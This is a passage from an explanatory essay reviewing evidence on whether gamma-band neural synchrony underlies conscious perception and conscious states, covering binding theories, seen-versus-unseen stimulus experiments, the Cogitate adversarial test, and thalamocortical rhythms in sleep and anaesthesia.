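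Even in 1990, Crick and Koch did not make 40 Hz synchrony a condition of all awareness. If people were aware only of the object they were attending to, the rest of the scene should disappear, and it doesn't seem to. So Crick and Koch tentatively added "fleeting awareness", a brief form with a large capacity that relies on built-in or well-practised combinations of features and doesn't need temporary binding by synchrony. If it exists, people can be aware of things without this synchrony.

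In *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch (2003) no longer gave synchrony a special place. They described consciousness in terms of coalitions, groups of neurons that support one another and compete with other groups. The winning coalition lasts for a while, and its content is what the person is conscious of. They listed synchronised firing as one of several things that might be special about activity that reaches consciousness, along with a sustained high firing rate, firing in bursts, and the involvement of a special type of neuron. They also denied that the right kind of firing in one small group of cells is enough, because the firing would have little effect if the cells' output synapses stopped working, and because an isolated group can't produce consciousness. On this view, neurons don't produce an experience just by firing in step at 40 Hz.

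### Synchrony between distant areas

Other researchers also focused on synchrony but cared more about which neurons were synchronised. In *Time, Assemblies, and Consciousness*, Engel (1998) suggests that synchronous firing joins scattered neurons into assemblies, and that it may also be how the brain selects some information over the rest. The Chilean neuroscientist Francisco Varela tried to explain the unity of a mental moment through brief phase-locking between widely separated brain areas. He was interested in the locking itself, which could occur in more than one frequency band.

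Wolf Singer and Lucia Melloni developed this into a theory of consciousness. According to Closer To Truth's *Singer and Melloni's Large-Scale Synchrony*, they hold that a content becomes conscious only when distant, specialised areas briefly synchronise, usually in the gamma band. Separate areas can process information in detail, even for its meaning, without it becoming conscious. A slower theta rhythm often paces the gamma activity. Gamma synchrony accompanies changes in what a person is conscious of, and theta helps to maintain that content, which might explain why experience seems continuous although each gamma burst is short. The experimental support comes from comparing stimuli people notice with stimuli they miss.

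The theory therefore requires synchrony between distant areas. A strong gamma rhythm within one patch of cortex wouldn't be enough, however large the field it produced. Distant areas can be phase-locked without adding much to each other's fields, so the theory could be true even if field strength had nothing to do with consciousness.

### What coincident spikes can do

Synchrony could matter to the brain because the effect of each input on a neuron leaks away within milliseconds, so inputs add up best when they arrive together. Suppose each of 50 inputs raises the voltage by 0.4 mV, the rise decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and the cell fires if it gets 15 mV above rest. If all 50 arrive together, the voltage rises by 20 mV and the cell fires. If they arrive evenly over 100 milliseconds, there is one every 2 milliseconds, and the average rise is only:

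0.5 inputs per ms × 0.4 mV × 10 ms = 2 mV

The cell stays silent, although it received the same number of spikes. (The numbers are only illustrative.) So a synchronised group can drive cells that an unsynchronised group can't. Crick and Koch gave this as one reason why 40 Hz firing might have more effect than the same amount of random firing. Their other reason was that 40 Hz firing might set off 40 Hz resonances elsewhere.

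However, the advantage depends on the receiving cell's starting voltage. If other inputs already hold it 14 mV above rest, the extra 2 mV is enough to make it fire, and the spikes needn't coincide. Roelfsema therefore treats the importance of synchrony as an empirical question, whose answer may vary between brain regions.

Mark Histed and John Maunsell tested in mice whether synchronous firing is easier to detect. They made neurons in the primary visual cortex sensitive to light and stimulated them with either a strong flash lasting 3 milliseconds or a weak one lasting 100. The strong flash produced a synchronous burst and the weak one a small, prolonged increase in firing, but the total number of extra spikes was the same. The mice detected the two equally well, and pulsing the light at gamma frequencies made no difference. This is good evidence that synchrony doesn't help a mouse notice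 extra activity. It is weaker evidence against the idea that synchrony binds features together, because the mice only had to detect that something had happened. Synchrony might still mark for other neurons which features belong together.

If synchrony matters because of what it does to receiving neurons, other hardware could presumably do the same job, since binding by synchrony is a system of labels. Qualia Computing's blog post *The Binding Problem* (2016) makes this criticism, arguing that the neurons would simply have two channels, one for which feature is present and one for which other features go with it. A program could use a number for the second channel, giving red, bus and moving the label 1 and green, van and still the label 2, and later steps could combine only features with the same label. Ordinary software already does something similar. Roelfsema describes networks that mark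 which pixels of a photograph belong to which cyclist, with no oscillations in the hardware.

Anyone who thinks synchrony matters only because it binds features, or because it gives some signals more influence than others, should allow that a conventional chip could do the same job. Crick and Koch seem to be in this position. They insisted that only explanations at the neural level would solve the problem of consciousness, and they complained about the "pernicious influence" of the digital computer on psychology. But their complaint was that the brain doesn't work like such a computer, which doesn't show that a machine that works differently from the brain couldn't be conscious. They also set aside the question of why experiences feel as they do, so their theory does not identify those feelings with a rhythm.

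Singer and Melloni's theory is harder to classify. Closer To Truth says that they locate consciousness in the dynamical configuration and "not the anatomical substrate", which suggests that other materials could also support it. It also raises the possibility that the sense of presence is what it feels like for large neural systems to synchronise. If that means the synchrony itself is the experience, their theory is substrate-bound but permissive, requiring a real physical rhythm but accepting it in any material. If synchrony matters to them only because it integrates information, though, a program that integrated the information in some other way would also suffice.

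### Does the brain use synchrony to group features?

The neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon criticised binding by synchrony in 1999 because it describes how the brain might mark features as belonging together, but not how the brain works out that they do. For example, the brain must establish that the red belongs to the bus before the right neurons can fire in step. Crick and Koch had already written that the system has to decide which neurons must oscillate together, and that this is "probably not an easy task". Synchrony therefore can't be the whole solution, but it could still play a part, because the brain has to pass on the result once it has worked it out.

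Recordings challenged the theory more directly. As early as the 1990s, Golledge, Hilgetag and Tovée reported in *Information processing* that new results cast doubt on the functional role of synchrony. In the best test that Roelfsema describes, monkeys were trained to follow a curve mentally. A monkey looked at a point connected to one of two curves and had to find the red circle at the other end of that curve while ignoring the second curve. This required grouping the pieces of the target curve and separating them from the second curve. If synchrony binds features, neurons in the primary visual cortex should synchronise more when they respond to pieces of the same curve than to pieces of different curves.

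The researchers found no gamma synchrony. Two of the three monkeys showed a slower, very weak synchrony, with correlations of around 0.01, and it was equally strong whether or not the pieces belonged to the same curve. The third monkey showed none. Researchers could also design images for which grouping reduced synchrony.

Firing rates did follow the grouping. Neurons responding to the target curve fired more than those responding to the distractor, and the increase began near the fixation point and spread along the curve. Roelfsema concludes that the brain binds an object's features by raising the firing rates of the neurons that represent them, which amounts to paying attention to the object. The brain would bind one object at a time this way, whereas binding by synchrony allows several at once. In Medical Xpress' *How does our brain create a coherent image when we look at different objects?*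 (2023), he says that many scientists still believe in the synchronisation theory although "we have known for years that it is incorrect".

He also cites an experiment in which researchers silenced the primary visual cortex of mice just after its first response to an image. The mice could still detect a striped pattern on a plain grey background, but not a figure on a textured one, so the later activity is necessary for telling figures from backgrounds. But silencing neurons removes both the timing and the rate of their spikes, so the experiment isn't evidence for one kind of label over the other.

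Distance is another problem. Gamma synchrony disappears between neurons more than a few millimetres apart, but the neurons that respond to a giraffe's head and legs can be centimetres apart even within the primary visual cortex. Synchrony between areas is also weak. *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health* notes that delays between visual responses in different areas of a monkey's brain can reach 70 milliseconds, nearly three cycles at 40 Hz. It argues that a central relay such as the thalamus can synchronise distant oscillators despite the delays. Mathematical models and even experiments with lasers show that this is possible, but they aren't evidence that the visual system does it.

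Finally, gamma depends heavily on the image. Hermes (2019) built a model that accurately predicted the size of gamma responses recorded from the surface of the human visual cortex for 86 images. Only a small subset of the images produced large responses. If gamma were necessary for seeing a coherent object, one would expect more of them to do so. Hermes suggests that gamma is a sign that the cortex is adjusting its sensitivity, and not a basic way of communicating what the eyes see. The frequency of gamma also changes with contrast, so neurons responding to high-contrast and low-contrast parts of the same object would tend to oscillate at different rates.

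### A reply from coupled oscillators

Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, argue that gamma synchrony's dependence on contrast and distance is what a grouping mechanism needs. If everything synchronised, the mechanism could not keep separate things apart.

Their argument relies on the theory of weakly coupled oscillators. In the simplest case, two patches of cortex have preferred frequencies that differ by Δω, in radians per second, and each pulls the other towards its own phase with strength K. The phase difference φ between them then changes at this rate:

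dφ/dt = Δω − 2K sin φ

Since sin φ is never more than 1, the right-hand side can reach zero only if Δω is no greater than 2K. In that case the patches settle into a fixed phase relation. Otherwise their phases keep drifting apart. Patches that prefer 40 and 44 Hz differ by about 25 radians per second, so they lock only if K is at least about 12.6 per second. In the visual cortex, patches that respond to similar contrasts oscillate at similar frequencies, and nearby patches are more strongly connected. Only elements that are similar and close together should therefore synchronise.

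The researchers tested whether human vision follows the same rule. Eight people looked at a screen full of small striped rings and had to say whether a rectangle hidden in the pattern was upright or lying on its side. The rings inside the rectangle varied less in contrast than those outside but had the same average contrast. The experiment combined five levels of variation in contrast with five spacings between the rings, and each person completed 750 trials per session.

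An increase of one standard deviation in contrast variation cut the odds of a correct answer by about 44%, and the same increase in the spacing between rings cut them by about 23%. Participants were at least 75% accurate only in a roughly triangular region of the 25 conditions, as the theory predicts. A model of the visual cortex made of coupled oscillators produced a similar region, although its connection strengths came from recordings in macaques and not from the participants' answers. Participants also improved over eight daily sessions, and a version of the model in which practice strengthened the connections predicted much of the improvement. When the rectangle moved to a different part of the screen, performance fell back to about the level of the second session. This fits learning in an early visual area, where each neuron responds to its own part of the scene.

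These results show that synchrony could separate a figure from its background, but they give only weak reasons to think it does. Karimian and colleagues recorded no brain activity, and a reviewer whose report appears with their paper writes that the match with behaviour is meaningful, "but it is not a demonstration of mechanism". The features of the image almost completely determine synchrony in the model, so any other process that responded to those features in a similar way would fit nearly as well. Synchrony did predict people's answers better than the difference in firing between the figure and the background, but the advantage was only about 1.4 times its standard error. Those firing rates also came from the same oscillator model, which has no feedback from higher areas and no attention, so the comparison didn't test Roelfsema's theory. Karimian and colleagues grant that a more sophisticated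 theory based on firing rates might work.

The study also concerns grouping among nearby elements. It makes the local character of gamma less of a problem for binding by synchrony within one area, but Singer and Melloni's proposals require synchrony between distant areas, where the evidence from recordings is weakest. The study did not measure awareness, because participants only judged the orientation of a rectangle.

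The monkey recordings are the most direct evidence on whether synchrony follows grouping, and they went against the theory. They also weaken Brown's argument that experience is synchronised activity, because one of its premises is that the brain represents things by synchronised firing. Synchrony might still accompany awareness even if it doesn't bind features, but the binding problem can no longer be used to support this. That claim needs evidence that synchrony changes when a person becomes aware of something.

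## Does gamma activity track what people consciously see?

The evidence for binding by synchrony is weak, but gamma activity could still change whenever someone becomes aware of something. To test this, researchers compare brain activity when the stimulus is the same but the experience differs. Typically they show a picture so briefly or faintly that people notice it on only some trials, ask each time whether they saw it, and compare the seen trials with the unseen ones. Any activity that differs is a candidate for what makes vision conscious.

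The claim that gamma synchrony is necessary for seeing and the claim that it is sufficient need separate tests. One clear case of seeing without gamma synchrony would refute the first, and gamma synchrony in response to an unseen stimulus would refute the second. If seeing simply is gamma synchrony, both claims must be true.

### How the comparison can mislead

Sometimes the seen and unseen stimuli aren't the same. In backward masking, a second image (the mask) follows the first so closely that people miss the first. Researchers often make the first image visible by changing or removing the mask, so the change in the mask may explain part of the difference in brain activity. Showing identical stimuli at the threshold of visibility avoids this problem.

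Attention is a harder confound to remove, because people are more likely to notice a stimulus they are already attending to. *Modulation of Oscillatory Neuronal Synchronization by Selective Visual Attention* (Fries, Reynolds and colleagues, 2001) reports recordings from area V4 in macaques that attended to one stimulus and ignored others. Neurons responding to the attended stimulus were more synchronised at 35 to 90 Hz than nearby neurons responding to the ignored stimuli, which the monkeys could presumably also see. So extra gamma on trials where people see the stimulus may only show that they were paying more attention.

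Someone who has seen a stimulus also makes a decision about it, remembers it and prepares an answer, and all of this shows up in the recording. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies that used electrodes inside the human head and describes three ways to avoid asking for a report. Researchers can show stimuli that people overlook while busy with another task, then point the stimuli out and show them again. They can also infer what people see from involuntary eye movements, or vary the strength of the stimulus and assume that people see strong ones more often. All three methods are imperfect because people with nothing to report may pay less attention, or may still silently make decisions about what they see.

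Tiny involuntary eye movements, which happen even when people try to keep their eyes still, are a problem mainly for scalp recordings. The eye muscles produce a short electrical pulse at the start of each movement, which adds gamma-band power to the EEG. In 2008 Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues recorded the EEG and eye position together and found that the best-known gamma response in scalp EEG, a broad burst 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, was tightly locked to these movements. The burst comes at that time because the eyes jump less just after a picture appears and then more often. How often they jump can depend on the picture and the task, so measured gamma power can differ between two conditions because people moved their eyes differently. Electrodes inside the brain also record gamma, so not all of it is an artefact, but the problem casts doubt on many earlier EEG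 results.

### Rivalry, hidden faces and masked words

When each eye receives a different image, people usually see one image at a time. Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues (1997), in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception*, studied a similar effect in awake cats whose eyes had been misaligned since early life, so that they saw through only one eye at a time. The researchers could tell which of two moving patterns a cat saw because its eyes followed that pattern. When they showed each eye a different pattern, neurons in the primary visual cortex that responded to the pattern the cat still saw fired more closely in step, with a more regular gamma rhythm, while neurons that responded to the other pattern fired less closely in step. Firing rates did not change in either group.

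This is good evidence that synchrony in an early visual area can follow perception when firing rates don't. But the synchrony may reflect the brain's selection of one eye's signal over the other's, since the later macaque study shows that selecting a stimulus raises gamma synchrony even when the animal can probably see the alternatives. The eye movements show which pattern dominated, but we have to assume that the cat was conscious only of that pattern.

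In 1999, Eugenio Rodriguez, Varela and colleagues extended this research to people and to synchrony between distant brain areas. They used high-contrast black-and-white pictures that look like faces when upright but usually like meaningless blotches when upside down, and participants pressed a key to say whether they saw a face. *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* describes what appears to be this result. About 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, distant areas synchronized near 40 Hz, but not when the picture was upside down. The synchrony then broke up and returned around the time of the key press.

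The experiment compares seeing a face with seeing blotches. People were conscious of something in both cases, so it could show at most that synchrony accompanies recognising what one sees. The second period of synchrony suggests that synchrony also accompanies preparing or making a movement. The first period began at about the time when involuntary eye movements become more frequent, and the experiment came nine years before anyone had shown how much these movements affect gamma recordings.

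*Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* (Melloni, Molina and colleagues, 2007) compared seen with unseen stimuli. Fifteen Spanish speakers were shown a word for 33 milliseconds between two masks and had to say whether a second word, shown about half a second later, was the same. The brightness of the masks determined whether the first word was visible. Participants got 94.5% right when it was visible and 52.2%, no better than guessing, when it was invisible. The brain still processed the invisible words, because in a separate experiment with 20 people, an invisible word of a related kind made them about 15 milliseconds faster at classifying the next word.

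Visible and invisible words raised local gamma power by similar amounts. But 80 to 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, phase-locking between electrodes at 50 to 57 Hz was higher for visible words, with many electrode pairs locked within and between the hemispheres. About 50 milliseconds later, visible words began to produce a larger voltage wave over the front of the head, which Melloni and colleagues associate with working memory. They suggest that the brief synchrony gives a word access to consciousness and triggers the processing that follows, but leave open whether the experience corresponds to the synchrony itself or only to the whole sequence.

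The study handles some of the obvious objections well. If eye movements had produced the effect, gamma power should have risen, but it did not differ (p = 0.448). Signals spreading through the head from one strong source are also an unlikely explanation, because the locked signals often had different phases and the locking did not fade with distance. The researchers also subtracted the responses to the masks alone.

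The statistical evidence is thin, though. The p-value for the main result was 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had first searched the same recordings for times and frequencies at which the conditions differed, which tends to make the effect in the chosen window look stronger than it is. The locked signals were also recorded at the scalp, so nobody knows which neurons produced them.

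### Electrodes inside the brain

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and these electrodes give much cleaner signals than electrodes on the scalp. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009), Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues recorded from 176 sites in ten such patients. Words appeared for 29 milliseconds, and on some trials a mask after the word made it invisible. The researchers isolated the response to the word by subtracting the response to the same sequence with a blank in its place.

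Between 100 and 200 milliseconds after they appeared, invisible words raised power at 50 to 100 Hz about as much as visible ones did. The increase soon faded for invisible words, but for visible ones it lasted much longer and spread further forward in the brain. A local increase in gamma power therefore can't be enough for conscious seeing.

Across 1,283 pairs of recording sites, visible words raised phase synchrony in the beta band (13 to 30 Hz) between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the words appeared. Invisible words produced no significant change. In the upper gamma band, visible words strongly raised power but not synchrony, while in the beta band synchrony rose and power fell. Because power and synchrony can change separately, a rise in gamma power is poor evidence for gamma synchrony.

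Melloni and Gaillard and their colleagues agree that seen words bring more synchrony between distant brain areas. Melloni's group found it around 100 milliseconds and above 50 Hz, while Gaillard's found it 200 milliseconds later and in the beta range, below 30 Hz. Gaillard's group cites the delays between distant areas as a reason to expect the slower rhythm. Their evidence is limited because they made words visible by removing the mask and could rarely record from the front and back of the same patient's brain at once. If the beta result is right, it supports Varela's general idea that brief long-distance synchrony marks a conscious moment, but not a special role for 40 Hz.

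Later intracranial work has mostly measured high-gamma activity, often defined as 70 to 150 Hz, which researchers use to estimate firing rates rather than to detect a rhythm. Stockart and colleagues describe an experiment with five patients in which high-gamma activity in a face-responsive region tracked reports of how visible a face was more closely than the strength of the picture. This links firing in the visual cortex to seeing, but it does not show whether the neurons fire in step.

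### Knowing what to look for

Jaan Aru and colleagues (2012) helped six patients see degraded pictures in two ways, by making the pictures clearer and by showing the patients intact versions beforehand. Both made the patients report seeing the pictures more often. If gamma activity in the higher visual areas reflects conscious perception, both should also raise it. Of the seven recording sites that responded to a particular category of picture, six responded more when the picture was clearer, and none responded more when the patient had seen the intact version beforehand.

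The result suggests that this gamma activity reflects input from the eyes rather than what the person experiences. But the experiment can't rule out another possibility raised by Stockart and colleagues, that seeing the picture beforehand only made patients more willing to say they saw it. With only seven sites, it also can't show that gamma activity elsewhere in the brain is unaffected by prior knowledge.

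In a series of EEG experiments, Michael Pitts and colleagues (2014) separately varied whether people were aware of a stimulus and whether it mattered to their task. Relevant stimuli produced a strong gamma response, but irrelevant ones did not produce the usual response even when people were aware of them. The gamma response that earlier studies had associated with awareness therefore seems to reflect using the stimulus for a task after perceiving it. Scalp EEG picks up gamma poorly, so the irrelevant stimuli may have produced weak gamma activity that went undetected, but the earlier EEG studies had the same limitation.

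Valentin Wyart and Catherine Tallon-Baudry (2008) did find gamma activity that tracked awareness. They used MEG while people attended towards or away from faint stimuli that they saw about half the time. Mid-range gamma activity over the visual cortex was stronger for seen stimuli, whether or not people attended to them. Attention affected higher gamma frequencies for both seen and unseen stimuli. The study separates awareness from attention better than most, but not from reporting, because participants had to say whether they had seen the stimulus.

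High-gamma activity doesn't always increase when people consciously see something, and it can even decrease. Stockart and colleagues describe an experiment with nine patients in which a ring at a fixed contrast was visible after a fainter ring and invisible after a stronger one. Patients didn't have to report whether they saw it. In several parts of the brain, high-gamma activity rose for the invisible ring and fell for the visible one. The preceding ring differed between the conditions, so the result might reflect the change in contrast and not the experience.

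### Pictures that evoke little gamma

Dora Hermes and colleagues (2015) tested much more directly whether gamma is necessary. They recorded from the surface of the early visual cortex while patients looked at several kinds of image. Black-and-white stripes evoked a strong gamma rhythm, with a clear peak in the spectrum. Random noise patterns and many photographs did not, although people could easily see and recognise them. All the images raised activity over a broad range of frequencies, which again fits increased firing. Hermes and colleagues concluded that the rhythm is not necessary for seeing.

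Nicolas Brunet and colleagues, however, reported the same year that two macaques freely looking at photographs had a clear gamma peak in the primary visual cortex for every one of 65 images. The results may differ because of free eye movements, the choice of images or the species. Still, Hermes and colleagues need only some images that people see clearly without a gamma rhythm to show that the rhythm isn't necessary for conscious vision. Someone who thinks it is necessary could reply that the rhythm was present but too weak or too local for the electrodes to detect, even though the same electrodes easily detected it when the patients looked at stripes. That is possible, but it makes their claim much harder to test. They could also say that the important synchrony is outside the early visual cortex.

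### The Cogitate test

The largest test of synchrony between visual areas came from a dispute between two theories that aren't mainly about rhythms. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself in a way that does not reduce to the separate influences of its parts. Its supporters think the relevant human network is mostly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which builds on Baars's idea of broadcasting, a content becomes conscious when areas including the prefrontal cortex suddenly amplify it and make it widely available. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on predictions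 and pass marks before the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

The 256 participants were 120 people in fMRI scanners, 102 in MEG scanners and 34 epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. They saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button only when certain rare targets appeared. The main synchrony analysis used pictures from categories that were irrelevant to the task at the time. People saw these pictures clearly but had no reason to report them, which removes much of the problem Pitts and colleagues had found.

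Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that face and object areas would stay in gamma synchrony with the early visual areas V1 and V2 for as long as the person saw the picture. Supporters of global workspace theory predicted that the face and object areas would connect briefly with the prefrontal cortex, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared.

The implanted electrodes did show extra synchrony with V1 and V2, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and was at 2 to 25 Hz, below the gamma band. Most of it came from the wave of activity that any picture sets off. Two areas that each respond at a fixed delay after the picture will look phase-locked even if neither affects the other. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more likely the data are if there is no effect than if there is one. The factors for the implanted electrodes ranged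 from 1.15, which is almost no evidence against an effect, to 4.9, which is moderate evidence. The MEG recordings gave factors above 3 against gamma synchrony. The implanted electrodes also didn't show the synchrony with the prefrontal cortex that the workspace theory predicts.

Ferrante and colleagues then measured whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together, regardless of phase. The connection between object areas and V1 and V2 now appeared in the gamma band, but only briefly. Connections with the prefrontal cortex also appeared, at about the time the workspace theory predicted. The analysis was exploratory, and it measured shared changes in strength rather than phase synchrony.

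The failure to find sustained synchrony is a serious problem for the prediction, but the recordings were weakest in the areas most relevant to it. Only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Phase is also difficult to estimate from large electrodes because noise easily disturbs it.

The other results give reasons both to trust and to doubt the null result. A program trained on high-gamma activity at the back of the brain could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy for about as long as the picture was on screen. The equipment could therefore detect a sustained signal. That signal seems to reflect firing rate more than synchrony. However, information about which way a face was pointing disappeared from the implanted recordings after about half a second, although people presumably still saw its direction. If the recordings missed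 that, they may have missed some synchrony too.

Ferrante and colleagues note that synchrony theory does not predict sustained connections. Singer and Melloni can accept a short burst, such as the one of roughly 100 milliseconds found in the 2007 study. But Cogitate found no short burst of gamma phase synchrony either, which is at least discouraging for them. Cogitate had no unseen pictures, so it could test whether synchrony is necessary but not whether it is sufficient.

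The workspace theory also did badly. It predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the study's more important lesson concerns the measurements and not the theories. This seems right for synchrony, because the main question is whether individual neurons fire in step, and Cogitate did not record individual neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, where such recordings are much easier to make.

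### Changing the rhythm from outside

The experiments described so far changed what people saw, or waited for it to change, and then measured the rhythm. Researchers can also try to change the rhythm first, by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp, and then test what people see. Two groups did this with a display in which pairs of dots flash at the corners of a square, so that people see them move either sideways or up and down. If people look at the centre, sideways motion crosses from one half of the visual field to the other, so the two hemispheres have to combine their signals, while up-and-down motion stays within one half.

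In 2014 Daniel Strüber and colleagues applied 40 Hz currents over both sides of the back of the head. People saw sideways motion less often when the two currents were half a cycle out of step, but not when the currents were in step or when stimulation was at 6 Hz. The same year, Randolph Helfrich and colleagues recorded the EEG during similar stimulation. Currents in step increased gamma synchrony between the hemispheres and currents out of step reduced it, and what people saw changed accordingly.

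This is the best evidence that gamma synchrony helps the brain group what it sees, and it goes against Roelfsema's view that synchrony has no part in grouping. But currents applied to the scalp also stimulate the skin and eyes, it is unclear how far they entrain neurons in the cortex, and the EEG signal of interest is tiny compared with the current at the same frequency. Most importantly, people saw moving dots throughout, so the stimulation changed which motion they saw but did not make an experience appear or disappear. Many things that happen before an experience can change its content, including eye movements, so this doesn't show that the synchrony is the experience.

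### Is gamma synchrony necessary or sufficient for seeing?

A gamma rhythm in the early visual cortex is almost certainly not necessary for conscious vision, because people clearly see images that evoke no detectable rhythm there. Gamma synchrony between distant areas probably isn't necessary either, but the evidence is less decisive. Gaillard and colleagues found long-distance synchrony in the beta band rather than the gamma band, and Cogitate found no long-distance gamma synchrony when people viewed a clearly visible picture. Both studies might have missed synchrony among small groups of cells. Stockart and colleagues say that only microelectrodes can confirm whether individual neurons lock their spikes to a particular phase of a rhythm. The human single-neuron studies they review mostly compare how strongly neurons respond, so synchrony at this scale remains largely untested.

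Gamma activity within one area is not sufficient for conscious perception. Invisible words raised local gamma power in both of the main word experiments, at first by about as much as visible words did. This result concerns power, which doesn't guarantee synchrony. It is still unknown whether synchrony between distant areas is sufficient. Invisible words have not produced much of it, so there is no clear counterexample, but nobody has shown that producing it makes an unseen stimulus visible. Most of the favourable results can be explained by attention or by what people do with a stimulus once they have seen it.

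The attention explanation is less damaging to Prinz than to others, because he thinks that consciousness requires attention and that gamma is how the brain attends, so he should expect gamma to follow attention. The results in which people are aware of a stimulus without a detectable gamma response are the problem for him. Brown expects the relevant synchrony in the prefrontal cortex rather than the visual cortex, and he doesn't name a fixed frequency, so these experiments don't refute his proposal, but they don't give much reason to believe it either. A theory of this kind could move to the beta band, as Gaillard and colleagues' results suggest, but it would then have to explain why synchrony at that frequency in particular should feel like something.

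## Do brain rhythms distinguish waking from sleep, anaesthesia and seizures?

To find out what makes a brain conscious at all, researchers compare states such as waking and deep sleep. Comparing seen with unseen words can't answer this, because people who miss a briefly flashed word are still conscious of the screen and the room. If experience depends on a rhythm, that rhythm should be present when people are awake or dreaming and missing when they are unconscious.

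The neurophysiologist Rodolfo Llinás proposed the best-known theory of this kind. It centres on the thalamus, through which almost all signals from the senses pass on their way to the cortex. The cortex sends back even more fibres than it receives from the thalamus, and these connections form a thalamocortical loop.

### Two ways for a thalamic cell to fire

The thalamic cells that send signals to the cortex fire differently depending on their membrane voltage. During waking, chemicals such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline keep these cells at about −60 mV. At this voltage they fire steadily, and a stronger input produces more spikes, so the cortex receives a fairly faithful copy of the signal.

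In deep sleep the supply of these chemicals drops and the cell's voltage falls to about −70 mV or below. The cell can still fire, because its membrane contains calcium channels that are locked at the waking voltage but unlock after about a tenth of a second at this lower voltage. Even a small input can then open them. Calcium rushes in, the cell fires a burst of perhaps two to ten spikes at several hundred per second, and the channels lock until the voltage next drops.

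A burst is about the same size whatever triggers it, so it gives the cortex little information about the input. Bursts also tend to spread. They excite the reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of inhibitory cells around the thalamus, which inhibits many thalamic cells at once. This inhibition unlocks the thalamic cells' channels together, and the cells burst together when it wears off. The loop can therefore produce a strong, widespread rhythm while transmitting very little information.

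### Llinás's theory and the dreaming brain

Llinás distinguished specific loops, each connecting a part of the thalamus that handles one kind of signal, such as input from the eyes, with the matching area of the cortex, from a nonspecific loop involving cells in the central thalamus whose fibres spread over much of the cortex. He thought that both kinds resonate near 40 Hz when a person is conscious, and that the specific loops supply the content of experience while the nonspecific loop unites it by supplying a common rhythm. A pyramidal cell fires more strongly when it receives input from both at the same moment than from either alone. The theory would explain why damage to the specific loop for vision can cause blindness, whereas damage to the central thalamus on both sides can cause a coma.

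The main evidence came from Llinás and Ribary (1993). *Coherent 40-Hz oscillation characterizes dream state in humans* recorded the magnetic fields outside the heads of five adults. It found strong, coherent 40 Hz activity during waking and rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when dreams are most vivid, and much less in deep sleep. During waking and REM sleep, the rhythm's peaks at the front and back of the head were up to 12 or 13 milliseconds apart, about half a cycle.

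A sound restarted the rhythm's cycle when people were awake but not during REM sleep. Llinás concluded that waking and dreaming are much the same internal activity, which the senses can steer only when a person is awake. This would explain why dreamers have rich experiences but usually don't notice noises around them.

The result is attractive, but it comes from only five people, and muscle activity is a serious concern. *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience* (2024) describes an experiment in which Emma Whitham and colleagues temporarily paralysed two men. Gamma power in their scalp recordings fell by a factor of 10 to 200. Deep sleepers have relaxed muscles and still eyes, so some of the difference between waking and deep sleep may not come from the brain. However, muscle activity would not easily explain an orderly delay from the front of the head to the back.

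A theory based on the beta band, which some of the word experiments suggested, fits dreams less well. *Human Rapid Eye Movement Sleep Shows Local Increases in Low-Frequency Oscillations* compared REM sleep with restful waking in 12 people, using 256 electrodes on each, and repeated the analysis with another 33. Activity from 8 to 20 Hz, which includes much of the beta band, was lower all over the head in REM sleep. Dreams in REM sleep are often vivid, which suggests that vivid experience doesn't require strong activity in that range.

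### Deep sleep

In deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between activity and silence about once a second or less often, with each silence lasting up to several hundred milliseconds. Huge numbers of them do this together, which produces the large slow waves in the EEG and makes deep sleep more synchronous than waking at low frequencies. Gamma activity still occurs in fragments during the active periods.

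Most people who wake from deep sleep early in the night remember little or nothing, but people sometimes dream in non-REM sleep. In 2017 Francesca Siclari and colleagues woke people repeatedly and asked what they had just experienced. Slow-wave activity at the back of the cortex was lower before reports of a dream, in both REM and non-REM sleep. Slow waves in this region therefore seem to indicate the absence of experience better than sleep stage does.

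In *40 Hz visual stimulation during sleep evokes neuronal gamma activity*, researchers shone a light flickering at 40 Hz through the closed eyelids of 30 healthy people. It raised 40 Hz power during waking, REM and non-REM sleep, although less during sleep, and people slept about as well as on a control night. More 40 Hz power apparently doesn't wake people up. But the light might have made their dreams more vivid, which measures of sleep quality wouldn't show, and a response to a flickering light needn't involve the nonspecific loop. So the experiment is evidence against a theory based on 40 Hz power alone, but not against Llinás's more elaborate theory.

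### Gamma under anaesthesia

Anaesthesia is harder to distinguish from waking by gamma activity. Vanderwolf (2000), in *Are neocortical gamma waves related to consciousness?*, recorded gamma waves of roughly 30 to 80 Hz from the cortex of rats. Under surgical anaesthesia with ether, isoflurane or urethane, gamma was continuous whenever the recording lacked large slow waves, and was often larger than in normal waking. Some waking rats had large slow waves, either spontaneously or after drugs, and their gamma came in the broken pattern typical of quiet sleep. The gamma pattern therefore depended on the slow waves, not on whether the animal was awake. Vanderwolf didn't claim to know whether the anaesthetised rats were conscious, but if they weren't, strong, continuous gamma activity is not sufficient for consciousness.

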